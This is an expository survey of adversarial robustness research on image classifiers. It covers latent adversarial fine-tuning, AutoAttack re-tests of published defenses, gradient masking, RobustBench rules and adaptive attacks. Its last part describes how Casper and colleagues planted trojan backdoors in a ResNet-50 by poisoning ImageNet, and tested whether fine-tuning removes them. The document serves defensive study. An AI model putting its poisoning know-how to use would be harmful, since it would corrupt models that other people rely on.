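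Suppose a layer has three activations, and a pixel attack on one image changes them from (1.2, 0.5, 0.0) to (1.0, 0.9, 0.1). The largest change is 0.4. If the largest change for a second image is 0.6, the average is 0.5. With a constant of 1, the latent attack may then change each activation of every image by up to 0.5.

With budgets set this way, adversarially trained networks were less accurate under attacks on their hidden layers than under attacks on the pixels on every dataset. Accuracy generally fell as the attack moved to deeper layers, then rose again in the last few.

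This does not mean that an attacker who can change only pixels can easily fool the network. The latent attack can move every activation by the full budget in any combination, and many of those combinations may not correspond to any image. Casper and colleagues make this point about latent attacks in general. For example, suppose a layer has two activations, both equal to 1, and the rest of the network answers correctly as long as their sum is above 1.2. Suppose also that any pixel attack that lowers one activation raises the other by the same amount, up to 0.5. No pixel attack can then change the sum, so the network is robust to pixel attacks on this image. But the formula gives a latent budget of 0.5, so a latent attack can lower both activations to 0.5, which brings the sum to 1.0 and changes the answer.

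Kumari and colleagues nevertheless had a reason to expect that stronger hidden layers would help the whole network. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, so the output of a network with a small constant cannot change much when the input changes slightly. If the first part of a network has a constant of 2 and the second part a constant of 3, the whole network's constant is at most their product, 6. Lowering the second constant to 2 lowers this limit to 4, as long as the first stays the same.

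They estimated these constants near the test images by adding random noise. Adversarial training lowered the whole network's constant compared with standard training, but there was no such pattern in the sub-networks. Random noise rarely finds the direction of greatest stretch, so these estimates are probably too low. The argument also gives only an upper limit on how much the output can change, so it makes the method plausible, but experiments are needed to show whether it works.

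### The fine-tuning algorithm

The method starts from an adversarially trained network and a chosen hidden layer $m$. Each update runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and attack the pixels with PGD, as in ordinary adversarial training.
2. Compute the loss on the attacked images, $L_{\text{input}}$.
3. Run the unmodified images forward to layer $m$ and set the latent budget from the formula above.
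4. Run PGD on the activations at layer $m$, within that budget.
5. Pass the perturbed activations through the remaining layers and compute the loss, $L_{\text{latent}}$.
6. Update the weights to lower a weighted sum of the two losses:

$$L = \omega\, L_{\text{input}} + (1-\omega)\, L_{\text{latent}}$$

The best weight for the input loss on CIFAR-10 was $\omega = 0.2$, which gave the latent loss a weight of 0.8, four times as much. If the input loss on a batch is 1.5 and the latent loss is 2.0, the total is $0.2 \times 1.5 + 0.8 \times 2.0 = 1.9$.

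The latent attack starts from the activations of the unmodified image, so the network is never trained on pixel and latent perturbations in the same pass. Park and Lee's SLAT, by contrast, perturbs the pixels and hidden layers together, using a single gradient step.

Each update requires two PGD attacks. The second takes less compute than the first because it runs only through the layers after $m$. Fine-tuning takes only one pass through the data for SVHN, two for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, and five for CIFAR-100. But the model must first go through full PGD training, and Park and Lee point out that the method depends on how well that training went.

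### Results on five datasets

Kumari and colleagues compared their method with two controls that started from the same network and trained for the same number of passes. One continued adversarial training. The other used the latent algorithm but replaced the adversarial perturbation at the hidden layer with Gaussian noise, to check whether random perturbations would work as well.

The attack budget was 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for the other datasets. The shorter PGD attack used 10 steps for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, 8 for Restricted ImageNet, and 40 for MNIST.

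| Dataset | Fine-tuning | Clean | Shorter PGD | PGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 87.27% | 47.12% | 46.19% |
| CIFAR-10 | Feature noise | 87.31% | 46.99% | 46.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | Latent adversarial | 87.80% | 53.84% | 53.04% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 60.38% | 22.72% | 22.21% |
| CIFAR-100 | Feature noise | 60.27% | 22.44% | 21.86% |
| CIFAR-100 | Latent adversarial | 60.94% | 27.03% | 26.41% |
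| SVHN | Adversarial | 91.88% | 54.58% | 53.52% |
| SVHN | Feature noise | 92.45% | 54.69% | 53.96% |
| SVHN | Latent adversarial | 91.65% | 60.23% | 59.97% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Adversarial | 91.83% | 17.52% | 16.04% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Feature noise | 91.59% | 18.81% | 17.32% |
| Restricted ImageNet | Latent adversarial | 89.86% | 22.00% | 20.11% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 98.40% | 93.75% | 92.92% |
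| MNIST | Feature noise | 98.28% | 93.59% | 92.16% |
| MNIST | Latent adversarial | 98.38% | 94.21% | 93.31% |

Latent fine-tuning beat further adversarial training under 100-step PGD by 6.9 points on CIFAR-10, 4.2 on CIFAR-100, 6.5 on SVHN, 4.1 on Restricted ImageNet and 0.4 on MNIST, where there was little left to gain. Gaussian noise made almost no difference on most of the datasets, so the benefit came from choosing the perturbations adversarially.

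Continued adversarial training may have done nothing because the network had little left to learn from pixel attacks on its training images, though Kumari and colleagues do not discuss the reason. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, had an average loss of only 0.02 on its attacked training images. Attacks on the hidden layers still caused errors, so training against them still had something to correct.

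Clean accuracy was higher after latent adversarial fine-tuning than after further adversarial training on CIFAR-10 (by 0.5 points) and CIFAR-100 (by 0.6). It was lower on SVHN (by 0.2), Restricted ImageNet (by 2.0) and MNIST (by 0.02, or two images out of 10,000). On SVHN, all three methods ended above the starting network's 91.13%. Casper and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that latent adversarial training can improve both robustness and clean accuracy, but only the results on the two CIFAR datasets support this.

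On Restricted ImageNet, the latent method classifies more images correctly on average only if at least a third of them are attacked. Robust accuracy was low for all three methods, probably in part because the perturbation budget of 8/255 is about six times what Yang and colleagues list as usual for this dataset.

Even on CIFAR-10, the method recovered little of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The same architecture reached 95.01% with standard training and 87.25% with adversarial training, a loss of 7.8 points. Latent fine-tuning raised the adversarially trained model's accuracy to 87.80%, still 7.2 points below standard training. On CIFAR-100, the model reached 60.94% after latent fine-tuning, 17.1 points below the 78.07% from standard training.

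### Choice of layer, loss weight and attack

The table gives results for the best-performing layer on each dataset. This was layer 11 for CIFAR-10, 10 for SVHN, 7 for CIFAR-100 and Restricted ImageNet, and 2 for MNIST, counting layers sampled evenly through the network. If these layers were chosen by test accuracy, the figures are slightly too favourable.

With $\omega$ fixed at 0.2 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose as the perturbed layer moved deeper, then fell for the last few layers. Kumari and colleagues connect this with their earlier measurements, in which deeper hidden layers were easier to attack, except near the end of the network. Fine-tuning seems to help most at the layers that were weakest before it.

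They also varied $\omega$ at layer 11. They report that robust accuracy increased with $\omega$ and then levelled off, and that clean accuracy began to fall beyond that point. Robust accuracy must drop somewhere above $\omega = 0.2$, because at $\omega = 1$ the latent loss disappears and the method becomes the further adversarial training that reached only 47.12%.

Other experiments on CIFAR-10 changed how the method perturbs the hidden layers.

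| Perturbation during fine-tuning | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| PGD at layer 11, $\ell_\infty$ budget | 87.80% | 53.84% |
| PGD at layer 11, $\ell_2$ budget | 88.02% | 53.46% |
| PGD at layer 5, 7, 9 or 11, chosen at random for each update | 87.31% | 53.50% |
| FGSM at layer 11 | 87.26% | 48.83% |

Replacing PGD with FGSM removed most of the gain in robustness, so the method needs several gradient steps at the hidden layer. The choice of norm hardly mattered. Picking a random layer for each update also had little effect on robustness, and it avoids a search for the best layer.

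The gain in clean accuracy over further adversarial training was 0.04 points with random layers, and it disappeared with FGSM. Half a point on CIFAR-10 is about 50 test images, and the paper doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs, so the evidence for a gain in clean accuracy is much weaker than the evidence for a gain under PGD.

### Results under AutoAttack and black-box attacks

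Training with attacks on the hidden layers could have masked the network's gradients. The preprint reports two tests that help rule this out, using black-box attacks that estimate the gradient from the network's outputs, at a larger budget of 12/255. Under a bandit attack, which reuses information from earlier queries, the latent network had 35.37% accuracy and the ordinary adversarially trained one had 25.64%. Under SPSA, which estimates the gradient from random changes to the image, the figures were 51.55% and 46.65%.

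Croce and Hein then included the latently fine-tuned CIFAR-10 network in their 2020 tests. AutoAttack lowered its robust accuracy from the published 53.04% to 49.12%, and that of Mądry and colleagues' contest network from 47.04% to 44.04%. The latent network's lead shrank from 6.0 points to 5.1.

The comparison is reasonably fair, because the fine-tuning started from a network with the same architecture and the same robust accuracy of 47.04%. But the published figures come from PGD attacks with 100 steps for the latent network and 20 for the contest network. Croce and Hein did not test the two control methods, so these results don't show exactly how much of the lead over further adversarial training would remain.

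The lead also depended on the attack. It was 7.1 points under the version of Auto-PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss, about 2 points more than under the version that targets specific wrong classes (4.9), FAB (4.8) or Square Attack (5.1). The attacks used in fine-tuning also raised the training loss, so the network may have become especially good at resisting attacks of that kind.

Two passes of fine-tuning produced a substantial improvement of 5 points, but a network with plain adversarial training did about as well in the same tests, with 49.25% robust accuracy and 87.03% clean accuracy. The fine-tuned network's result is ordinary by current standards, since the robust CIFAR-10 networks that Bunzel charts range from 27% to 64% under AutoAttack.

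### Hidden layers in stronger tests

If hidden layers are easy to attack, attacking them might help find better pixel attacks. Kumari and colleagues tried this with a method called Latent Attack. It first searches for a change to the hidden activations that causes an error. It then searches for a change to the pixels, within the usual budget, that brings the activations as close as possible to the altered ones. It repeats these two stages several times.

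Latent Attack lowered accuracy about as much as PGD. On MNIST it lowered accuracy to 90.78%, compared with 92.52% for 100-step PGD. On CIFAR-100 it lowered accuracy to 22.87%, compared with 23.01% for ten-step PGD, and on CIFAR-10 the figures were 47.46% and 47.41%. These small differences suggest that an attacker who can change only pixels cannot produce most of the harmful activations that latent attacks find. Latent Attack also worked best at the first or second layer, whereas fine-tuning on the CIFAR datasets worked best much deeper in the network.

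*LAFEAT* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2021) used hidden layers more successfully. It leaves the network under test unchanged and trains a small extra classifier for each hidden block to predict the label from that block's output. The attack then changes the pixels to mislead a weighted mixture of an extra classifier and the network's own output. Only the original network's answer counts in the final score. The block just before the output was usually the most useful to attack.

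Yu and colleagues ran their attack, LAFEAT, on 20 CIFAR-10 defenses. It lowered robust accuracy further than AutoAttack did on every one, with fewer forward passes in the worst case. The difference was about 0.1 percentage points for ordinary adversarially trained networks and larger for defenses that had relied on misleading PGD. One defense had a published robust accuracy of 78.68%, which AutoAttack reduced to 13.42% and LAFEAT to 11.16%. Yu and colleagues did not test Kumari and colleagues' network.

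Yu and colleagues also asked whether training the hidden layers would improve a network's defense. They trained two wide residual networks on images attacked with seven-step PGD, and in one of them they also trained the extra classifiers on those images. Unlike latent adversarial training, this method attacks only the pixels.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 100 steps | LAFEAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 79.56% | 47.06% | 41.05% |
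| Output and hidden blocks | 83.53% | 47.17% | 41.26% |

Clean accuracy rose by 4.0 points and accuracy under attack by only 0.1 to 0.2, although Yu and colleagues present this as an improvement in robustness. The comparison covers a single pair of networks, and the first had an unusually low clean accuracy for its size. The wide network of Mądry and colleagues reached 87.3% with the same kind of training. The extra classifiers may therefore have made up for a weak training setup, and a better-trained network might gain less.

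## Forty-nine defenses re-tested with one standard attack (2020)

Croce and Hein used AutoAttack to re-test 49 deterministic models, meaning networks with no random components. For all but one, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points for 13 models and by more than 30 for 8. The latently fine-tuned network lost about 4 points. Several defenses that had seemed both more accurate and more robust than Mądry and colleagues' network turned out to be less robust. Adversarial training held up much better, but two networks with plain adversarial training can differ by 9 points.

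### Defenses that had seemed to avoid the trade-off

Croce and Hein collected models from recent conference papers. They used the original weights when available and otherwise retrained the network with the published code. They ran the same attack with the same settings on every model, using the whole test set (or 1,000 images for ImageNet).

About half of the models lost less than 4 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The one model that lost nothing had a published robust accuracy of 52.81%, and AutoAttack gave 52.84%. Its developers had tested it using PGD with 200 steps and 180 restarts, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack.

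The most surprising results came from CIFAR-10 defenses with high clean accuracy. At a budget of 8/255, the table compares five of them with Mądry and colleagues' contest network. Wang and Zhang trained the two bilateral networks.

| Training method | Clean | Published robust accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral adversarial training, network 1 | 92.80% | 58.6% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral adversarial training, network 2 | 92.82% | 66.9% | 26.93% |
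| Sensible adversarial learning | 91.51% | 57.23% | 34.22% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 90.25% | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.04% |

The network in the last row had the lowest published accuracy on both clean and attacked images. In the re-test, it had the highest robust accuracy but still the lowest clean accuracy. The other defenses can still be useful. Feature scattering, for example, classifies more images correctly on average than this network unless attackers alter more than about 28% of them. But its higher clean accuracy comes with lower robustness, as in the TRADES experiments with a small weight.

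Of the CIFAR-10 networks tested at about 8/255, 18 had a published robust accuracy above that of Mądry and colleagues' network. In the re-test, ten stayed above it and eight fell below. Croce and Hein observe that the most robust defenses were all variations or fine-tuned versions of adversarial training.

Three other CIFAR-10 networks had clean accuracies between 89% and 94%, but AutoAttack reduced their robust accuracy to less than 0.3%. One of them, trained with a special loss function instead of cross-entropy, had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. Another network, trained with both the same loss and adversarial training, had 43.48% robust accuracy under AutoAttack and 80.89% clean accuracy. The two networks differ in depth, but adversarial training seems to account for nearly all of the robustness.

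### Step size and vanishing gradients

Most of the original papers had relied on PGD or a weaker attack. To find out why PGD failed, Croce and Hein ran it on the same models with three step sizes, using the cross-entropy loss, 100 steps and five restarts. These are some of the resulting accuracies, where $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget.

| Network | Step $\varepsilon/10$ | Step $\varepsilon/4$ | Step $2\varepsilon$ | AutoAttack |
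|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 36.64% |
| Restricted hidden space | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 0.28% |
| Jacobian regularization | 1.89% | 1.89% | 9.67% | 0.26% |
| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 78.94% | 78.94% | 40.22% |
| Special loss, no adversarial training | 85.72% | 85.73% | 85.67% | 0.00% |

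The step size changed the result by less than 2 points for Mądry and colleagues' network and by 10 points for feature scattering. No single step size was best for every network, so a tester who fixes one in advance will overestimate the robustness of some of them. Adding steps does not solve this, because the loss usually stops rising after the first few.

A step of $2\varepsilon$ sometimes works well, which is surprising because it is large enough to move a pixel value from anywhere in its allowed range to one end. With a budget of 8 levels, for example, the range and the step are both 16 levels. PGD then only jumps between images whose pixels are at these extremes. Croce and Hein describe this as an informed random search, and suspect that the defenses it works on have a loss surface that ordinary gradient steps cannot climb.

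The last two rows of the table show a different failure, since changing the step size made no difference at all. Neural level sets is the defense mentioned earlier whose gradients were zero almost everywhere. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the image is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

where $z_i$ are the logits and $p_i$ the probabilities. The smallest positive number in ordinary single-precision arithmetic is about $10^{-45}$, so every coefficient rounds to zero once the correct logit leads all the others by a little more than 100.

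The ratio loss in AutoAttack avoids this problem. For a correctly classified image it is

$$-\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three largest logits in order. Logits of 8, 5 and 2 give $-3/6 = -0.5$, and so do logits of 8,000, 5,000 and 2,000. The attack raises this value towards zero, where the top two classes tie.

On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across the 43 models trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy gave a mean robust accuracy of 54.84%. An automatically adjusted step size lowered this to 54.00%, and also switching to the ratio loss lowered it to 48.53%.

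### Gradient masking

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had found similar failures two years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they examined nine defenses from a single conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. They broke six of these completely and one partially. The other two were Mądry and colleagues' method and a closely related one. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network below the published 47%.

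They call masking that follows from a defense's design "obfuscated gradients" and distinguish three forms. Some defenses include an operation that has no useful derivative. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes from one run to the next. Others process the image in a long loop, which makes the gradient shrink to nothing or grow without limit.

Suppose a defense rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32 before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Athalye and colleagues apply the real rounding when computing the classifier's output, but compute the gradient as if rounding had left the image unchanged. This gradient is approximate, but following it for many steps usually leads to an adversarial example. Against defenses that use randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over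 many runs.

The same paper lists five signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than an attack with many steps.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with an unlimited budget leaves some images correctly classified.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

Many researchers then argued that a defense was sound if it showed none of the signs on the list. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the signs might not cover every case, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list cannot support a firm conclusion.

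Adversarial training can also cause some gradient masking. On MNIST, the black-box Square Attack reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network to 88.56%, while the better of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack reduced it only to 90.57%. The thresholds in the network's first layer may be the cause. The effect is small, and on CIFAR-10 the gradient attacks were clearly stronger.

### Differences between adversarially trained baselines

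Croce and Hein's tests included three CIFAR-10 networks with plain PGD training. Robust accuracy was 44.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, 49.25% for one by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, and 53.42% for the early-stopped network of Rice and colleagues. This spread is larger than the gain reported for most new methods.

Engstrom and colleagues, students in MadryLab, released their network in 2019 with a software library for robust training. They reused the settings from standard training without tuning them for adversarial training, and expected that tuning would add a few points. The network has a clean accuracy of 87.03%, compared with 95.25% after standard training. Kumari and colleagues' latent fine-tuning did about as well as this network, so it was no more robust than untuned adversarial training.

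These networks have different architectures, which makes the comparison less certain. Engstrom and colleagues used a ResNet-50. The latently fine-tuned network and Mądry and colleagues' network are both WRN-34-10, a wide residual network. Rice and colleagues used WRN-34-20, which is twice as wide.

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) makes it possible to separate some of these influences. Pang and colleagues compared the training settings in 21 papers and found them highly inconsistent. Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each update, was set to 0.0001, 0.0002 or 0.0005. They then varied such settings one at a time, always stopping training early. The table lists three of their networks between those of Mądry and colleagues and Rice and colleagues.

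| Network | Architecture | Weight decay | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-10 | 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| Pang and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 86.97% | 53.26% |
| Rice and colleagues | WRN-34-20 | 0.0005 | 85.34% | 53.42% |

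Early stopping and a different schedule together account for about 4.7 of the 9.4 points between the first and last rows. The higher weight decay, a setting that many papers mention only in passing, adds 3.5 points, about three times the 1.1 points from doubling the width. This breakdown is rough because the networks come from separate projects and each result is from a single run.

The three weight decay values barely changed the clean accuracy of WRN-34-10, which stayed between 85.87% and 86.14%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 46.43% to 52.19%. Similarly, increasing the batch size from 128 to 512 images without adjusting the learning rate lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 56.60% to 50.17%, while clean accuracy rose by 0.2 points. A badly tuned baseline can therefore have normal clean accuracy and still make a new defense seem several points better than it is.

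With matched settings, TRADES has higher robust accuracy than plain adversarial training but loses a similar amount of clean accuracy. On WRN-34-10 with a weight decay of 0.0005, Pang and colleagues measured 53.80% robust and 85.48% clean accuracy for TRADES, compared with 51.93% and 87.38% for plain adversarial training, a difference of about 1.9 points on each measure.

That plainly trained network also has the same architecture as the latently fine-tuned one, but its robust accuracy is 2.8 points higher and its clean accuracy 0.4 points lower. Kumari and colleagues' method might still improve a well-tuned network, but we can't tell from their results because they started from a weaker one.

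The best settings also depend on the amount of training data. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that early stopping matters much less with 20 million generated images, because robust accuracy peaks at the end of training. Without generated images, it peaked less than a quarter of the way through a run of 400 passes through the training data.

### RobustBench's admission rules

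Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defense. They then built RobustBench with other researchers, which runs AutoAttack on every model submitted to its $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ leaderboards. They accept only models that meet three conditions, each meant to exclude defenses that make attacks fail without making the network more robust.

The network's gradients with respect to the image must generally be nonzero. This excludes defenses that round their inputs, as in the example above. Attackers can get around the rounding, but they have to tailor the method to each defense, which is hard to standardize.

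The network must also give the same output every time it processes the same image. A network with random components may classify an image correctly in one run and incorrectly in the next, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein had tested nine randomized models separately from the 49. All nine scored below their published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points, including one that fell from 47.6% to 9.92%.

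Finally, the network must not run an optimization procedure while classifying. Some defenses first search for a cleaned-up version of each image, and gradients through that search are unreliable or take a great deal of computation.

Developers of a defense must publish a paper and share the network's weights, and the RobustBench team then runs the test independently. The team also temporarily lists results without shared weights, marked as unverified.

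These rules exclude some defenses that may be robust. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness and even help prove it, and that excluding methods that use it may bias the leaderboard. They chose reliable figures over wider coverage, but plan to relax the rules if a dependable standard test for the excluded types appears.

### Attacks adapted to a defense

AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robustness even when the model meets all three conditions. One example is k-winners-take-all, the defense that scored 18.50% under AutoAttack. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, so its output jumps as the image changes. Square Attack lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points beyond the gradient attacks, which is a sign of masking. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, accuracy fell to 7.40%. AutoAttack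 now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense. Developers often test their own defenses this way, but they don't always try hard enough to break them. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke all 13 defenses they examined, even though each defense's developers had already tested it with an adaptive attack.

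Yao, Bielik and colleagues, in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021), automated part of this work. Their program searches through combinations of attacks, loss functions and changes to the network that make it easier to attack, such as removing a layer that hides the gradient. On 10 of 24 defenses, it lowered robust accuracy by 3 to 51 points more than AutoAttack. One of these was an adversarially trained k-winners network at a budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was 64.91% under AutoAttack and 63.56% after the program's first search. It fell to 17.70% when Yao and colleagues allowed each attack up to 30 seconds per image.

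The search did little better than AutoAttack against adversarial training itself. Their results differed by at most 0.08 points on five highly ranked RobustBench models that use it. The search also failed to lower the re-tested figure of about 37% for feature scattering, which suggests that this figure is close to the defense's true robustness.

Adaptive attacks have also changed how later leaderboard entries compare. As of April 2026, RobustBench lists three networks that add a component to an existing adversarially trained network and have clearly lower accuracy under other attacks than under AutoAttack. MeanSparse replaces hidden activations that are close to their average with that average. Stable Neural ODE adds a block whose output follows a differential equation designed to settle at stable points.

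| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on a 2024 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Stable Neural ODE, on a 2021 network | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

Each component seemed to add between 1.0 and 4.7 points of robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but under the best known attack, each modified network was less robust than the original. For MeanSparse, that attack used Athalye and colleagues' approximate gradients. For Stable Neural ODE, adding adversarial examples computed on the original network was enough to reveal the drop, and any developer who modifies an existing robust network could run the same check.

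## Adversarial and latent adversarial training compared on ImageNet (2024)

Most of the networks described so far were tested against the same kind of attack they were trained on, small changes to pixel values. Casper and colleagues, in a paper first posted in March 2024, studied failures that training did not cover, such as artificial snow or a hidden trigger planted in the network. In their ImageNet experiment, latent adversarial training gave better combinations of clean accuracy and robustness than adversarial training did. Most of the adversarially trained checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) were less robust to the unfamiliar attacks than the network they started from. The paper reports changes from that starting network and leaves out the standard pixel attacks, so its results cannot be compared directly with the AutoAttack figures in the previous section.

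### Two objectives with different aims

Let $h$ be the network up to a chosen hidden layer and $g$ the rest, as in Kumari and colleagues' method. Adversarial training minimizes the worst loss over changes to the image:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i + \delta_i)),\, y_i\big)$$

Latent adversarial training minimizes the worst loss over changes to the activations:

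$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \varepsilon} L\big(g(h(x_i) + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

The formulas differ only in where $\delta_i$ enters. Earlier work by Kumari and colleagues and by Park and Lee combined latent perturbations with pixel attacks, but this objective contains no pixel attack.

Casper and colleagues use latent perturbations only during training, to prepare the network for failures that its developers have not found. They do not assume that an attacker can change the network's hidden activations. They argue that the space of possible images is so large that a search through it can easily miss an image that makes the network fail. Hidden layers represent an image in a more compressed and abstract form, so a search there may trigger the same failure without finding an image that causes it.

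A snowflake, for example, can change some pixel values by 100 levels or more, far outside a budget of 8, so training on small pixel changes does not cover it directly. But snow can affect the network's answer only by changing the activations at the chosen layer. If the network answers correctly for every change to those activations within the latent budget, it also answers correctly when snow changes them by less than that budget. The same holds for a warped image or a sticker.

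The guarantee is useful only if the unfamiliar attack changes the activations by a small amount, and a strong attack may change them more. Latent attacks can also produce activations that no image produces. Casper and colleagues see this as an advantage, because these activations may cover failures that developers missed. But training on them could make the network defend against many changes that never occur, reducing its clean accuracy somewhat.

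Each training step runs as follows.

1. Run the images forward to the chosen layer.
2. Add a perturbation in a random direction, with a random length up to $\varepsilon$.
3. Run PGD on the perturbation for a fixed number of rounds.
4. Clip the perturbed activations to the range between the smallest and largest unperturbed activation in the batch.
5. Compute the loss with the original labels and update the weights of the whole network.

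Clipping is meant to stop the attack from pushing activations to values that the rest of the network never normally receives.

### Eight trojans and eighteen unfamiliar attacks

A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong label whenever a trigger appears in the image. Someone who can tamper with the training data can plant one by adding mislabelled images that contain the trigger. The network still works normally on other images, so clean accuracy does not reveal the trojan.

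Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in a ResNet-50 by fine-tuning it on a poisoned version of ImageNet. Four were triggered by a 64-by-64-pixel patch, which covers about 8% of a standard 224-by-224 image. The other four were triggered by natural features that already appear in some images. For each trigger, the network learned to output a randomly chosen wrong label.

Casper and colleagues then fine-tuned this network for one pass through the clean training set, using adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random latent perturbations. They gave the random perturbations the same norm as the latent attacks to check whether plain noise would work as well. They ran each method with several budgets and tested several checkpoints from every run. They measured accuracy on clean test images, on test images under each of 18 attacks not used in training, and on test images containing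 a trojan trigger.

The attacks came from the benchmark in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019). Each one applies an effect to the image, $x_{\text{adv}} = A(x, \delta)$, where $\delta$ holds the effect's settings. PGD then searches for settings that make the network misclassify the image. In the snow attack, for example, the settings are the intensities of individual flakes. Other attacks warp the image, overlay rings that look like wood grain, turn parts of it into coarse blocks, or alter the frequencies that the JPEG format uses to store it. Kaufmann and colleagues tested whether people could still recognize the images at medium strength.

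### A latent attack just before the pooling layer

On ResNet-50, Casper and colleagues perturbed the output of the last residual block. Only average pooling and one linear layer follow that block, so the strongest attack is easy to work out by hand. The calculation below is derived from this setup and is not a result in the paper. It assumes an $\ell_2$ budget and no clipping.

For a 224 by 224 image, the perturbed layer is a grid of 7 by 7 positions with 2,048 activations at each. Pooling averages each of the 2,048 channels over the $n = 49$ positions, which gives a vector $\bar h$. The linear layer computes the logit of class $k$ as $w_k^\top \bar h + b_k$. The margin of the correct class $y$ over a wrong class $k$ is therefore

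$$m_k = v_k^\top \bar h + b_y - b_k, \qquad v_k = w_y - w_k$$

If the attack adds $\delta_p$ at position $p$, the margin changes by $\frac{1}{n}\sum_p v_k^\top \delta_p$. Every position counts equally, so the best attack makes the same change everywhere, in the direction opposite to $v_k$. To use up a total budget of $\varepsilon$, the change at each position has length $\varepsilon/\sqrt{n}$, and the margin falls by

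$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\|v_k\|_2}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{\varepsilon\,\|v_k\|_2}{7}$$

Suppose there are only two channels, $v_k$ is (3, −4) with norm 5, and the budget is 2.8. The attack adds (−0.24, 0.32) at all 49 positions. This lowers the margin by 0.72 + 1.28 = 2, which equals 2.8 × 5 / 7. The attack therefore changes the label of an image with a margin of 1.5, but not one with a margin of 3.

An image thus withstands every unclipped attack at this layer if its margin over each wrong class $k$ is greater than $\varepsilon\|v_k\|_2/7$. Checking this takes one short calculation per class, whereas checking the whole network against pixel attacks is intractable. The formula closely resembles the one for linear classifiers under pixel attacks, in which the attacker subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin. At this layer, latent adversarial training essentially trains the network to have large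 margins in its last step.

Clipping weakens the attack. The last residual block ends in ReLU units, so the smallest activation in a batch is normally zero, and the attack cannot push any activation below that. If the first channel in the example is zero at every position, the attack cannot lower it and does best by using the whole budget on the second channel, which reduces the margin by 1.6 instead of 2. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on the damage from Casper and colleagues' clipped attacks, if they used an $\ell_2$ budget.

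The network can usefully increase its margins by changing its earlier layers so that they separate the classes more clearly. But it could also increase them by making all its activations larger. Doubling $\bar h$ doubles the part of the margin that depends on the image, while the attack still subtracts only $\varepsilon\|v_k\|_2/7$. The network would then appear more robust to latent attacks without any real improvement, because snow would also move its activations twice as far. Kumari and colleagues avoided this by setting the budget from the size of the changes that pixel attacks cause in the current network.

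Casper and colleagues also tried a normalized budget, which allows larger changes to activations that vary more, and found no clear difference in results. In the final version of the paper, this normalization depends only on how much each activation varies relative to the average, so doubling all the activations would leave the allowed perturbations unchanged. One pass of fine-tuning may be too short for the activations to grow much, but a longer run with a fixed budget would need a check for such growth.

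By the same calculation, random noise is probably a weak control at this layer. The grid has 100,352 activations, so a random perturbation of length $\varepsilon$ typically shifts the margin by only about $1/\sqrt{100{,}352} \approx 1/317$ as much as the worst perturbation of the same length. Without clipping, training with noise of that size is close to ordinary fine-tuning on clean images, but it is still useful for measuring how much of the trojan fine-tuning alone removes.

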